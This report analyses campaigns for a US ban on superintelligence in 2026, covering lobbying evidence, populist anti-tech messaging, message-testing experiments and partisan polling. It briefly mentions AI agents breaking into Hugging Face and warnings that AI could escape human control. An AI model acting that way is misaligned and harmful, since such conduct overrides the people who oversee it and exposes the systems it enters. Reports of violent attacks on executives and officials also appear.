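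The British and American reports also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. ControlAI mostly met parliamentarians in person and began with a mild request, while the Center for AI Policy described what happened when staff heard about a ban. The country, the audience or the request could explain the different results.

ControlAI's American work should be the most useful evidence, because it combines a blunt warning with an explicit demand for a ban. It shows that a group with this demand can get a lot of meetings, but we don't know how many of the people ControlAI met agreed, or how many would meet with it again.

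### Lost access, lost credibility or simple disagreement?

A meeting can go badly without harming an advocate's reputation. For example, a senator's aide might refuse to support a ban when a group asks her on Monday, but still take the group's call on Friday about a bill to protect whistleblowers.

- If she won't take the call, the group has lost access.
- If she takes the call but no longer trusts what the group tells her, it has lost credibility.
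- If she is as helpful as she would have been before Monday, she simply disagreed about the ban.

Only the first two outcomes support the claim that asking for a ban is costly.

Groups that support a ban still have a good deal of access to decision-makers. In September 2026, FLI held a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, among the scheduled speakers, along with House Democrats Don Beyer and Bill Foster. News reports don't name any of the four as sponsors of the ban, so supporting a ban hadn't limited FLI to guests who agree with it.

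Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, says the group's work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He testified, as did Bourgon and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. But we can't tell whether these groups would have received more invitations if they had asked only for safety tests.

Lost credibility is harder to detect because, García Martínez warns, parliamentarians are usually polite and won't tell a visitor that her idea is stupid. So she watches what they do afterwards, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. By this standard, ControlAI kept its credibility with a fair number of British lawmakers. There is no similar record for Washington.

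Simple disagreement is easy to find. On the day Sanders announced his plan, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president argued that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. He would presumably say the same to anyone who proposed a ban, however respectable.

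In a 2025 interview that Soares quotes, the interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. An advocate who got this reply in a meeting would not have won him over, but Vance was clearly willing to discuss the idea.

A blank stare may also mean that the listener doesn't understand the subject. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met in her first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". She also quotes an American advocate who met the director of a congressional district office in April 2025. The director asked for something to help explain what a data centre is. Someone who knows that little might look equally blank at a proposal for mandatory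 testing for dangerous capabilities, in which case a better explanation would help the advocate more than a milder request.

### Did the company leaders change what officials will discuss?

The company leaders' September 2026 calls for a slowdown should have helped campaigners, because a warning is harder to dismiss as science fiction when the people building the technology repeat it. García Martínez had relied on this effect since 2024, when she began showing parliamentarians the signatures of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

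Congress was already discussing these dangers before the company leaders spoke up. On 16 April, a congressional subcommittee's discussion of AI turned to fears of "destruction", along with more ordinary worries such as fake pornography and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Sanders announced his plan nine days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), so the essay can't have put a ban on the agenda. The summer's incidents better explain at least some of the new interest. Josh Hawley, for example, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

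The company leaders also failed to persuade some of the most important decision-makers. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. A day later, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. García Martínez has met a similar suspicion in Britain, where some parliamentarians think technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. When officials already distrust the industry, its support may make a warning less believable.

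AI company leaders may have made it respectable to discuss a slowdown but not a ban. An official who wants to reject prohibition can now quote Amodei, who considers even a pause undesirable. But a ban might seem less extreme once they agree that AI is moving too fast. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

Advocates were already debating a similar question in 2025. One of Soares's critics said officials had become more open to advocates' arguments almost entirely because AI was getting better. Soares thought blunt campaigners deserved more of the credit, and said congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. The events of summer 2026 have made it even harder to tell who is right.

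### A study that could settle the question

An advocacy group could test the claim with an experiment. The group would have to support both a ban and milder rules, so that it could honestly lead with either, and it should be new enough that officials don't already associate it with either position.

The group would ask American state legislators for meetings about AI, then randomly assign half the offices to hear a request for a ban and half to hear a request for mandatory safety tests. Every office would hear the same warning about the danger, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether officials were reacting to the warning or the request. The group should also state its request in the invitation, since some offices might refuse to meet anyone who wants a ban.

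Three months later, the group would ask every office for help with something small, such as a bill to protect whistleblowers. An independent researcher would record which offices replied, which agreed to another meeting and which supported the bill. If the offices that heard about a ban were less likely to reply or meet, asking for the ban had reduced the group's access. If they met the group just as often but were less likely to support the bill, asking had probably hurt the group's credibility. If there was no difference, officials who rejected the ban had only disagreed with it.

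The experiment would need more offices than Congress has. Suppose that 30% of offices that heard the mild request later supported the whistleblower bill, compared with 20% of those that heard about a ban. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the group would need about 290 offices for each message, or 580 in total, and Congress has only 535 members. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, but they may react differently from members of Congress, who hear from many more lobbyists.

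Existing groups could produce weaker evidence at much lower cost by publishing their records. ControlAI could report how many congressional offices it contacted, how many agreed to meet, what it asked for each time and how many agreed to a second meeting. The Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation could do the same for their milder requests. The groups would probably approach different offices, so the comparison would be imperfect, but much better than comparing two lobbyists' anecdotes.

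## Does populist, anti-tech campaigning help or hurt the case for a ban?

Attacking technology billionaires probably helps campaigners reach both the left and the right, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes anyone more likely to support a ban on superintelligence. In one American test, messages about jobs and children did better than messages about inequality or extinction. The biggest risk is that people who join a campaign against billionaires or data centres will settle for something other than a ban.

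### What makes a message populist?

Populist framing presents an issue as a conflict between ordinary people and a self-serving elite. Sanders and Casar's announcement of their bill clearly fits this definition. The Orlando Advocate's reprint opens with a promise to stop AI "oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", and Sanders adds that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" can't be allowed to write their own rules. "Corporate death penalty" is populist language too, because it likens dissolving a company to punishing a murderer. But the sponsors want "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" to develop the safety rules, so they are attacking wealth and power rather than expertise.

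Steve Bannon is harsher, saying in a statement about the dangers of unregulated AI that "the Oligarchs are finally being forced to admit they've lied from the beginning," according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The accusation is unfair to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who signed a public warning about extinction in 2023.

FLI used gentler language in its advertisements. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, quotes one that says "our hands built America" and that a machine can't "take pride in a hard day's work". It sets ordinary people against a machine. The elite appears only in the press release, where FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, accuses Silicon Valley corporations of creating technology "designed not to help us, but to replace us".

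Aguirre also said the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human", but *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reported it under a headline about an "advertising blitz against AI". The advertisement and the press release call for "common-sense safety standards" rather than a ban on superintelligence, and far more people already support such standards than a ban.

### Three messages that campaigners mix

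Campaigners often combine three claims: that AI is dangerous, that the billionaires who own it are dangerous, and that it harms jobs and towns. Sanders (2025) made all of these points except the harm to towns in a newspaper article, *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*. He warned that a few very rich men were shaping the future of humanity, that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, and that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet.

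All of these claims could be true, but they call for different remedies.

| Message | What would remove the threat? | Would a ban on superintelligence be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The machines are dangerous | Not building them, or proving that they are safe | Yes, if governments can enforce it |
| The billionaires are dangerous | Breaking up companies, public ownership or limits on political spending | No, because they would keep their money and their existing AI |
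| AI harms jobs and towns | Support for workers and limits on data centres | No, because existing AI can replace workers and needs data centres |

Suppose the government took over every AI company, built a superintelligence itself and shared the profits equally. That should please someone who only worried about billionaires, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who feared the superintelligence itself.

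The messages can even call for opposite policies. In November 2025 Sanders said OpenAI and other leading AI companies should be broken up so the technology would benefit "ordinary people", according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). A breakup would reduce the power of whoever runs OpenAI, but if four companies replaced it, the race would have more competitors, and they might find it harder to agree to slow down.

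The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt raised other complaints about AI when he backed FLI's call for a prohibition. He asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", according to Fortune (2025). These are reasons to regulate chatbots and advertising, but a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop either practice.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) says that nearly 300 people heard Sanders, while the institute counts more than 650 participants. Both figures could be right if people came and went during the day.

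The other speakers included the archbishop of San Francisco, several trade union leaders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that speakers largely agreed that AI needs stronger safeguards, but not on what those should be. Sanders and Bannon also agreed about whom to blame, with Bannon saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

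They disagreed about nearly everything else:

- **China.** Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party and send every Chinese national in an American AI lab back to China.
- **Congress.** Sanders was about to introduce his bill. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said "this is going to have to be executive action", according to The Next Web's *Sanders and Bannon call for an AI slowdown at the Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). His plan depended on Trump, who had called the danger a hoax the day before.
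- **The danger itself.** Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. Bannon said "We're not doomers", though he had signed FLI's call for a prohibition the year before. Neither Curi nor WKAR quotes him endorsing Sanders's bill.

The two men may agree more on computer chips, because the Sanders and Casar bill would also use export controls. But a treaty needs China's cooperation, and expelling Chinese researchers would do little to encourage it.

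Other speakers had come for different reasons. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from social media and AI. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, praised an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data. Both could get what they asked for while companies kept working towards superintelligence.

### Which messages work best?

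*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of them and chose the most and least compelling.

The jobs theme ranked first, the children theme also did well, and existential risk came last. Inequality, the theme closest to an attack on billionaires, did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34.

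This doesn't mean that warnings about extinction put people off, because one theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. The test also didn't show which causes people would act to support. Someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for retraining but have no interest in superintelligence.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment that did measure persuasion. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly chose some of them to read a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% among people who read no statement.

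The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. The effect on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again a couple of months later. Overall, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. But the drop came from the optimistic and balanced statements, which each reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points. A campaign that warns about job losses would presumably use something like the pessimistic statement, so this experiment gives little reason to expect it to gain or lose signatures.

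The most recent test was in July and August 2026, when focus groups of conservatives and liberals rated a script as they listened to it (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first version cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and Engagious says it was much more persuasive.

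This suggests that a true story about AI can make the danger feel real, so campaigners may not need a billionaire villain. However, Engagious gives no sample size or effect size. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so we can't be sure that the Hugging Face story made the difference.

The best evidence that attacking billionaires helps comes from Britain. *UK Compass*, a report on a YouGov survey of 2,774 adults in December 2025, says that promising to rein in "billionaire tech power" was the only pitch for AI regulation that appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform UK voters on the populist right. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business message, but that doesn't show it would beat a plain warning about superintelligence.

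None of the four tests seems to have measured support for a ban. A campaign group could measure it by giving half its sample a warning about superintelligence and the other half the same warning plus an attack on billionaires. It could then ask both halves to choose between a ban, data-centre limits and no new law.

### Do people distrust technology leaders?

Many people distrust AI developers, though opinion is more divided than Bannon's speeches suggest. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

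People are more cynical about who will profit. *UK Compass* found that 68% of British adults expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% expected it to benefit the working or middle class. In an American survey reported by Gizmodo, 55% agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, nearly twice the share who favored letting them profit as much as the free market allows. In the same survey, 64% said America was "rigged for the elite".

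The American figures appear to come from Blue Rose Research (2026), which also found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other over the past year. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the research a "Democratic Party messaging document" because the last slide covers which rhetoric on AI increases support for Democrats. That is a fair reason to be cautious about Blue Rose's choice of questions, but the British results suggest that the resentment is real.

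Distrust could also hurt the case for a ban, because a government would have to enforce it. *UK Compass* found that 80% of British adults distrusted the government's ability to control AI. One woman in the Engagious groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In an American test of messages about rising prices, voters blamed quarrelling politicians more than corporations and billionaires, according to *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance*. If people take "elite" to mean Congress, attacking the elite won't make them want a new federal department.

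### The case for populist campaigning

Populism can bring together people who agree on little else. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, Glenn Beck and the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing". In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist who helped Beck write a book agreed with Sanders about "unaccountable tech oligarchs" but was wary of new regulation, so even he might not support a ban.

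Populist campaigning also connects a remote danger to something people already resent. A warehouse worker who has never thought about superintelligence may know what it is like when her employer brings in a machine without asking her. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people see AI as part of a wider system that makes their lives less secure, and that campaigns about everyday harms can build demand for stronger rules in general.

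Populists blame corruption for Congress's inaction. Sanders told reporters that supporters must "rally the American people" to overcome a "corrupt campaign finance system", according to Common Dreams. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, blamed "political corruption" for the threat from AI, and the progressive journalist David Sirota replied, "This is the message" (Common Dreams). They have a point, given how much the industry spent on the 2026 elections. But money can't be the whole explanation, since the British government has also refused to act.

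Finally, staying quiet may leave the subject to other people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that by working behind the scenes, safety advocates left a vacuum for lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals". The forum post *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* says that the populist movement "is happening regardless" and that advocates should try to steer it.

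### Does it make enemies of insiders?

Campaigners depend on people inside the industry for warnings and technical knowledge. If an executive admits that AI is dangerous and Bannon treats it as a confession, the next executive may say nothing. But Amodei, at least, published a second, more detailed essay two months after the assembly.

Ordinary employees also don't seem to think attacks on oligarchs are aimed at them. Coxon agreed to appear at the same event as Bannon, and several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill.

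Being friendly to technology hasn't protected safety advocates from attack either. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, points out that the technology industry's allies on the right often attack them, even though safety advocates are perhaps the "most pro-technology camp" among the industry's opponents (Leicht).

Losing the executives' support might hurt the case for a ban more among liberals than among conservatives, since conservatives in the Engagious groups weren't convinced by the executives' warnings. Losing engineers' support would be worse, because Sanders and Casar's bill doesn't clearly distinguish superintelligence from existing AI, and its supporters need people who understand these systems to fix that.

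There is also a risk of violence. *AI populism's warning shots* reports that a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and that two people shot at his door two days later. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data centre and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". We don't know whether political speeches influenced any of them. But campaigners who describe executives as enemies of the people will find it harder to distance themselves from the next attack, and frightened officials may become less willing to meet protesters.

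### Will supporters settle for less than a ban?

Common Dreams reports an AP poll in which about 60% of voters, regardless of party, wanted limits on new data centres. Congress can respond to these voters without restricting superintelligence. WKAR reported that the House could vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. If it passed, a voter angry about her electricity costs might reasonably think that Congress had listened.

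Voters who worry about safety may accept something short of a ban too. Engagious found support for six milder measures, including off switches and government tests, even among people who weren't worried about a catastrophe. That fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer mandatory standards to the alternatives.

The best reply is that people can start with a local complaint and move on to a larger one. Sanders moved from a data-centre moratorium to a ban on superintelligence. But he was already worried about a catastrophe, so this was a smaller change for him than it would be for someone who only wants a quieter town.

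### Can a coalition survive its other disputes?

Leicht's main worry in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* is that a movement needs anger about jobs, the environment or big companies to grow, and that those causes could then take it over. This had already begun to happen in September 2026. Van Hollen said AI "should not be a partisan issue", but in the same video he accused Trump of giving technology investors a free hand in return for money, some of it for a ballroom. A Republican who was worried about superintelligence would have heard an attack on her president along with the part she agreed with.

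Leicht also fears that paid campaigning will make real public support look fake. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 to let states keep regulating AI partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. FLI can reply that independent polls find about as much support as its own polls do, and that its advertising doesn't explain the local votes against data centres.

He would prefer small groups with a single concern, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. This is sensible advice for someone who wants several modest laws, but it is less useful to supporters of a ban, because a group of artists worried about copyright has no particular reason to campaign against superintelligence.

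He also objects that movements can't easily change their demands, while good AI policy has to keep changing. His example is a training limit of about 10^25 operations, which he says had already become unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold for their pause. They might answer that they *want* to stop the kind of models companies are building now. A ban on superintelligence should stay workable longer, because it doesn't depend on how much computing power a model needs.

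Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. He says AI safety has no goal as ambitious, but a ban on superintelligence would be one. Leave voters didn't have to agree about immigration or trade, whereas Sanders and Bannon mostly agree about the oligarchs but disagree about what to do. The closest thing to a shared demand is FLI's 30-word statement, and campaigners could start by asking Bannon whether he would support a bill to enact it.

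## Is support for a ban becoming a party position?

Support for a ban is not yet a party position among voters. In early September 2026, 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar proposal, only 9 points fewer than Democrats. Members of Congress had already divided over AI by party in June 2026, three months before the bill appeared. The bill could deepen that split because all its known sponsors are on the left.

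### How a policy becomes partisan

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of elite cues in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He argued that most people have no settled view on most policies, so they answer a pollster with whatever considerations come to mind, and many of those considerations originally came from politicians. A policy becomes partisan roughly like this:

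1. Leaders of the two parties take opposite sides.
2. People who follow politics closely notice.
3. They accept the arguments from their own side and dismiss the others.
4. Opinion divides by party, first among these attentive people and much less among everyone else.

Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives tended to support it. Once prominent liberals turned against it, well-informed liberals did too, but liberals who paid little attention to politics changed much less.

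If the same thing happened with superintelligence, a Republican who never watches the news might keep telling pollsters she wants a ban, while her brother, who watches every Trump speech, might decide that a ban would help China.

A party gap could also open if voters switched parties to match their existing views. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, describes how American liberals and conservatives sorted themselves into separate parties this way from the 1970s to the 1990s. In his account, politicians made their positions clear enough for voters to pick the party that already suited them, rather than changing voters' opinions. On superintelligence, this would mean Republicans who want a ban becoming Democrats. Few people care enough about the subject to change party over it, so if a gap opens soon, elite cues are the likelier cause.

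### How far apart are Democrats and Republicans?

On most questions about restricting AI, majorities of both parties give the same answer, though the Democratic majority is somewhat larger. The main exception is a pause, which Kamala Harris's 2024 voters preferred by 30 points and Trump's by only 4, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

Questions about milder measures show similar gaps. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports Gallup's results on keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a poll on whether the government should review the most advanced models before their release. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports the smallest gap in the table, on a question about the danger itself.

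| Opinion | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | Data for Progress, Sept 2026 | 72% | 63% | 9 | Common Dreams |
| Wants to pause AI development to reduce the risks | Public First for Politico, Sept 2026 | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 | The Blaze |
| Supports a government review before release | AI Policy Institute | 76% | 64% | 12 | Star-Telegram |
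| Would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup with SCSP, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 | Vigers and Lall |
| Thinks AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, Sept 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Thinks AI will threaten the future of humanity | 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 | Cobb County Courier |

The gap between the parties' voters is 9 points for the Sanders and Casar proposal, which is the strictest, and 12 points for a review that would let companies carry on building. We might expect the opposite pattern if demanding a ban made AI a party issue among voters.

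Other polls also find little division. A CBS News/YouGov poll in mid-September found that views on AI didn't closely follow party. In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, Democrats, independents and Republicans were about equally likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* contrasts this with gaps of 65 to 76 points on "almost every other issue you could name". This overstates how common such gaps are, since Democrats and Republicans agree on many things, including not wanting a data centre nearby. But some issues do have gaps that large, and no AI question in the table comes close.

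Much of the 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters in support for a pause may come from different beliefs about the danger. In Politico's poll, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If everyone who wanted a pause was in these groups, about 81% of worried Harris voters wanted one, compared with 72% of worried Trump voters. If worried Trump voters had supported a pause at the same rate as worried Harris voters, 49% of all Trump voters would have wanted one instead of 44%. On this rough estimate, 5 of the 14 points come from different reactions to the danger and 9 from different beliefs about it.

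Party gaps also partly reflect who belongs to each party. Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans, by 30.1% to 25% in early 2026, but *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup data, finds that this gap becomes statistically insignificant after controlling for education. Demographics could also explain some of the party gap in opinions on a ban. In December 2025, Fox News found that women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and older voters to want slower development. Both groups lean Democratic, so some of the difference between the parties might exist regardless of what politicians say about AI.

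### Why these polls can't show a trend

Across the three September polls in the table, the gap between the parties grows from 9 points to 14 and then to 22, in about three weeks, just as Trump began attacking the idea of a slowdown. Because the pollsters asked different questions, this increase isn't good evidence that the parties moved apart, or for Zaller's account.

Because Trump is president, Democrats can complain about him more easily by saying that AI is moving "too fast" than by answering a question about a bill. The pollsters also compared different groups. Data for Progress surveyed likely voters, while Politico's pollster grouped people by their 2024 vote, and some of them no longer identify with the party they voted for.

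The 5-point difference between the Data for Progress and Politico gaps could also easily be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 8 points if about 480 Democrats and 480 Republicans answered the Data for Progress question and about 650 voters for each candidate answered Politico's. The 22-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the wording could explain it.

### What do repeated questions show?

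The best evidence of change comes from Pew, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but their share fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%.

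In two years, the gap between the parties shrank from 13 points, with Republicans more worried, to almost nothing by mid-2025. If both trends continue, Democrats will become the more worried party. Fox News polling offers some support for this. Between late 2023 and December 2025, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points overall, but by 10 among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen by less than 7 among Republicans.

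A third series, a daily survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), suggests the change happened around the November 2024 election, when Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support. The paper suggests that Elon Musk's association with AI may have worried Democrats, and that people may see more to gain from a new technology when their own party is about to run the government. It also warns that AI could become as politicised as climate science.

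The second reason also fits Pew's results. Republicans worried more about AI while Joe Biden was president, and less once Trump replaced him. If this reason is the main cause of the gap, the gap might reverse under a Democratic president, and Republicans could be more receptive to a ban proposed in 2029 than they are now.

None of these series measures support for a ban, and Pew's last reading came four months before FLI's call for a prohibition. Data for Progress could test this much better by repeating its September question, now that voters have had three months to hear from both parties.

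### What have party leaders been telling their supporters?

Republicans have mostly heard from their leaders that restricting AI helps China, and have also heard that Democrats want restrictions. In August 2026, a White House official told Axios that Democrats "want to stifle innovation" (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). The official was speaking after New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a moratorium in an argument about data centres and energy costs. Hochul and Trump had briefly sounded alike on the subject before she signed the order.

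Democrats have talked more about data centres than about superintelligence. No Democratic campaign advertisement from 2020 to 2024 mentioned data centres. In the 2026 campaign 659 did, and another 387 attacked the big technology companies, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to take advantage of voters' distrust of AI companies. That judgement now looks dated, because Democrats did campaign on this distrust, though mostly without asking for a ban.

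Since the election, some Democrats have claimed AI as their party's issue. Yassamin Ansari wants the party to push for a ban. According to Gândul's *Democrații iau în considerare să limiteze dezvoltarea accelerată a superinteligenței*, Ted Lieu promised hearings and reasonable safeguards, and blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for letting the industry develop unchecked. Both positions involve restricting AI, but they don't establish whether the party wants to prohibit superintelligence.

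Several people whom conservatives trust have contradicted Trump, including Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Bannon and Beck signed FLI's call for a prohibition. Humans First, a group whose activists have ties to the Tea Party movement, told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand" about data centres. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best (*Poll*, 2026).

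These cues may be slowing the split among voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts "MAGA Populists" as one of six groups in AI politics, separate from the "Tech Right" that funds campaigns against regulation. As long as those two groups disagree in public, a Republican can want strict limits on AI and still feel loyal to his side. But none of the conservatives above seems to have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, so someone who follows Bannon has heard that superintelligence should be stopped but hasn't heard that Congress should pass this bill.

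### Do voters trust either party on AI?

A party's cue should work better when people trust that party, but on AI many people trust neither. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39%, the largest group, trusted neither. The rest, nearly two in ten, trusted both equally, so a majority trusted at least one party.

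The Los Angeles Times reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party.

Trump's opinion may also carry less weight on AI than on other subjects. In the same poll, 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI. If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 45% of adults, at most about 70% of them could have approved, even if nobody else did.

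Distrust of the government is also partisan, which could affect support for a ban that a federal department would enforce. Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. These differences probably reflect who was president at the time. In May 2026, majorities of Democrats and independents still doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided, according to CBS News (2026).

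Democrats are keener on a ban than Republicans, but they also trust the present government less to run it. A Democrat who supports the Sanders and Casar bill might hesitate on learning that Trump would appoint the head of the department it would create.

### What happens when people learn who supports a ban?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a pollster describes the same ban to everyone but tells some respondents, chosen at random, that Sanders supports it or that Trump opposes it. Common Dreams doesn't say whether the Data for Progress question named the bill's sponsors. The 63% support among Republicans is impressive if it did, but if it didn't, some of them might have answered differently had they known who the sponsors were.

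The experiment closest to testing the effect of party sponsorship is in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). Some Americans were told about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others about Republican candidates doing so. They were then asked whether powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans much more than Democrats, about 41% said yes, so a good many Republican-leaning people were already open to a halt in 2024. But the experiment can't show whether a Democratic sponsor puts Republicans off, because the party names identified who had misused AI, not who wanted to halt it.

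*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the conservative think tank Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in wording as well as speaker, so voters may have preferred what Hawley and the Pope said, regardless of who said it. The institute also found that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies.

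There is better evidence on how people respond without a party cue. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the fictional politician had no party. People responded more to the statement that went against their initial optimism or pessimism about AI, which brought opinions closer together. In Zaller's account, people reject arguments they recognise as coming from the other side, and here they had no party name to help them recognise one.

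Research on other policies suggests that unfavourable party cues affect opinion more than favourable ones. In survey experiments about a hypothetical trade agreement, people became less supportive when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it, while favourable cues made little difference. If opinion on AI works the same way, Sanders's backing for a ban would reduce Republican support by more than Bannon's could raise it.

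### Did the campaign for a ban cause the split?

The timing suggests that FLI's call for a prohibition didn't cause the general division over AI. Republican voters were warming to AI by late 2024, and FLI didn't make its call until October 2025. That same month, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, two writers on technology, observed that Republicans were already following the Trump administration in doubting any regulation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025). In *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026), they argued that Trump's December order against state AI laws had made the divide clearer. That order targeted rules much milder than a ban.

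Congress also split along party lines early. A journalist sorted about 250 members by their public statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published in June 2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party held the opposite view. The journalist acknowledges that her method was subjective, and sponsoring a single safety measure could be enough for a member to count as critical. Two years earlier, though, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force had agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back.

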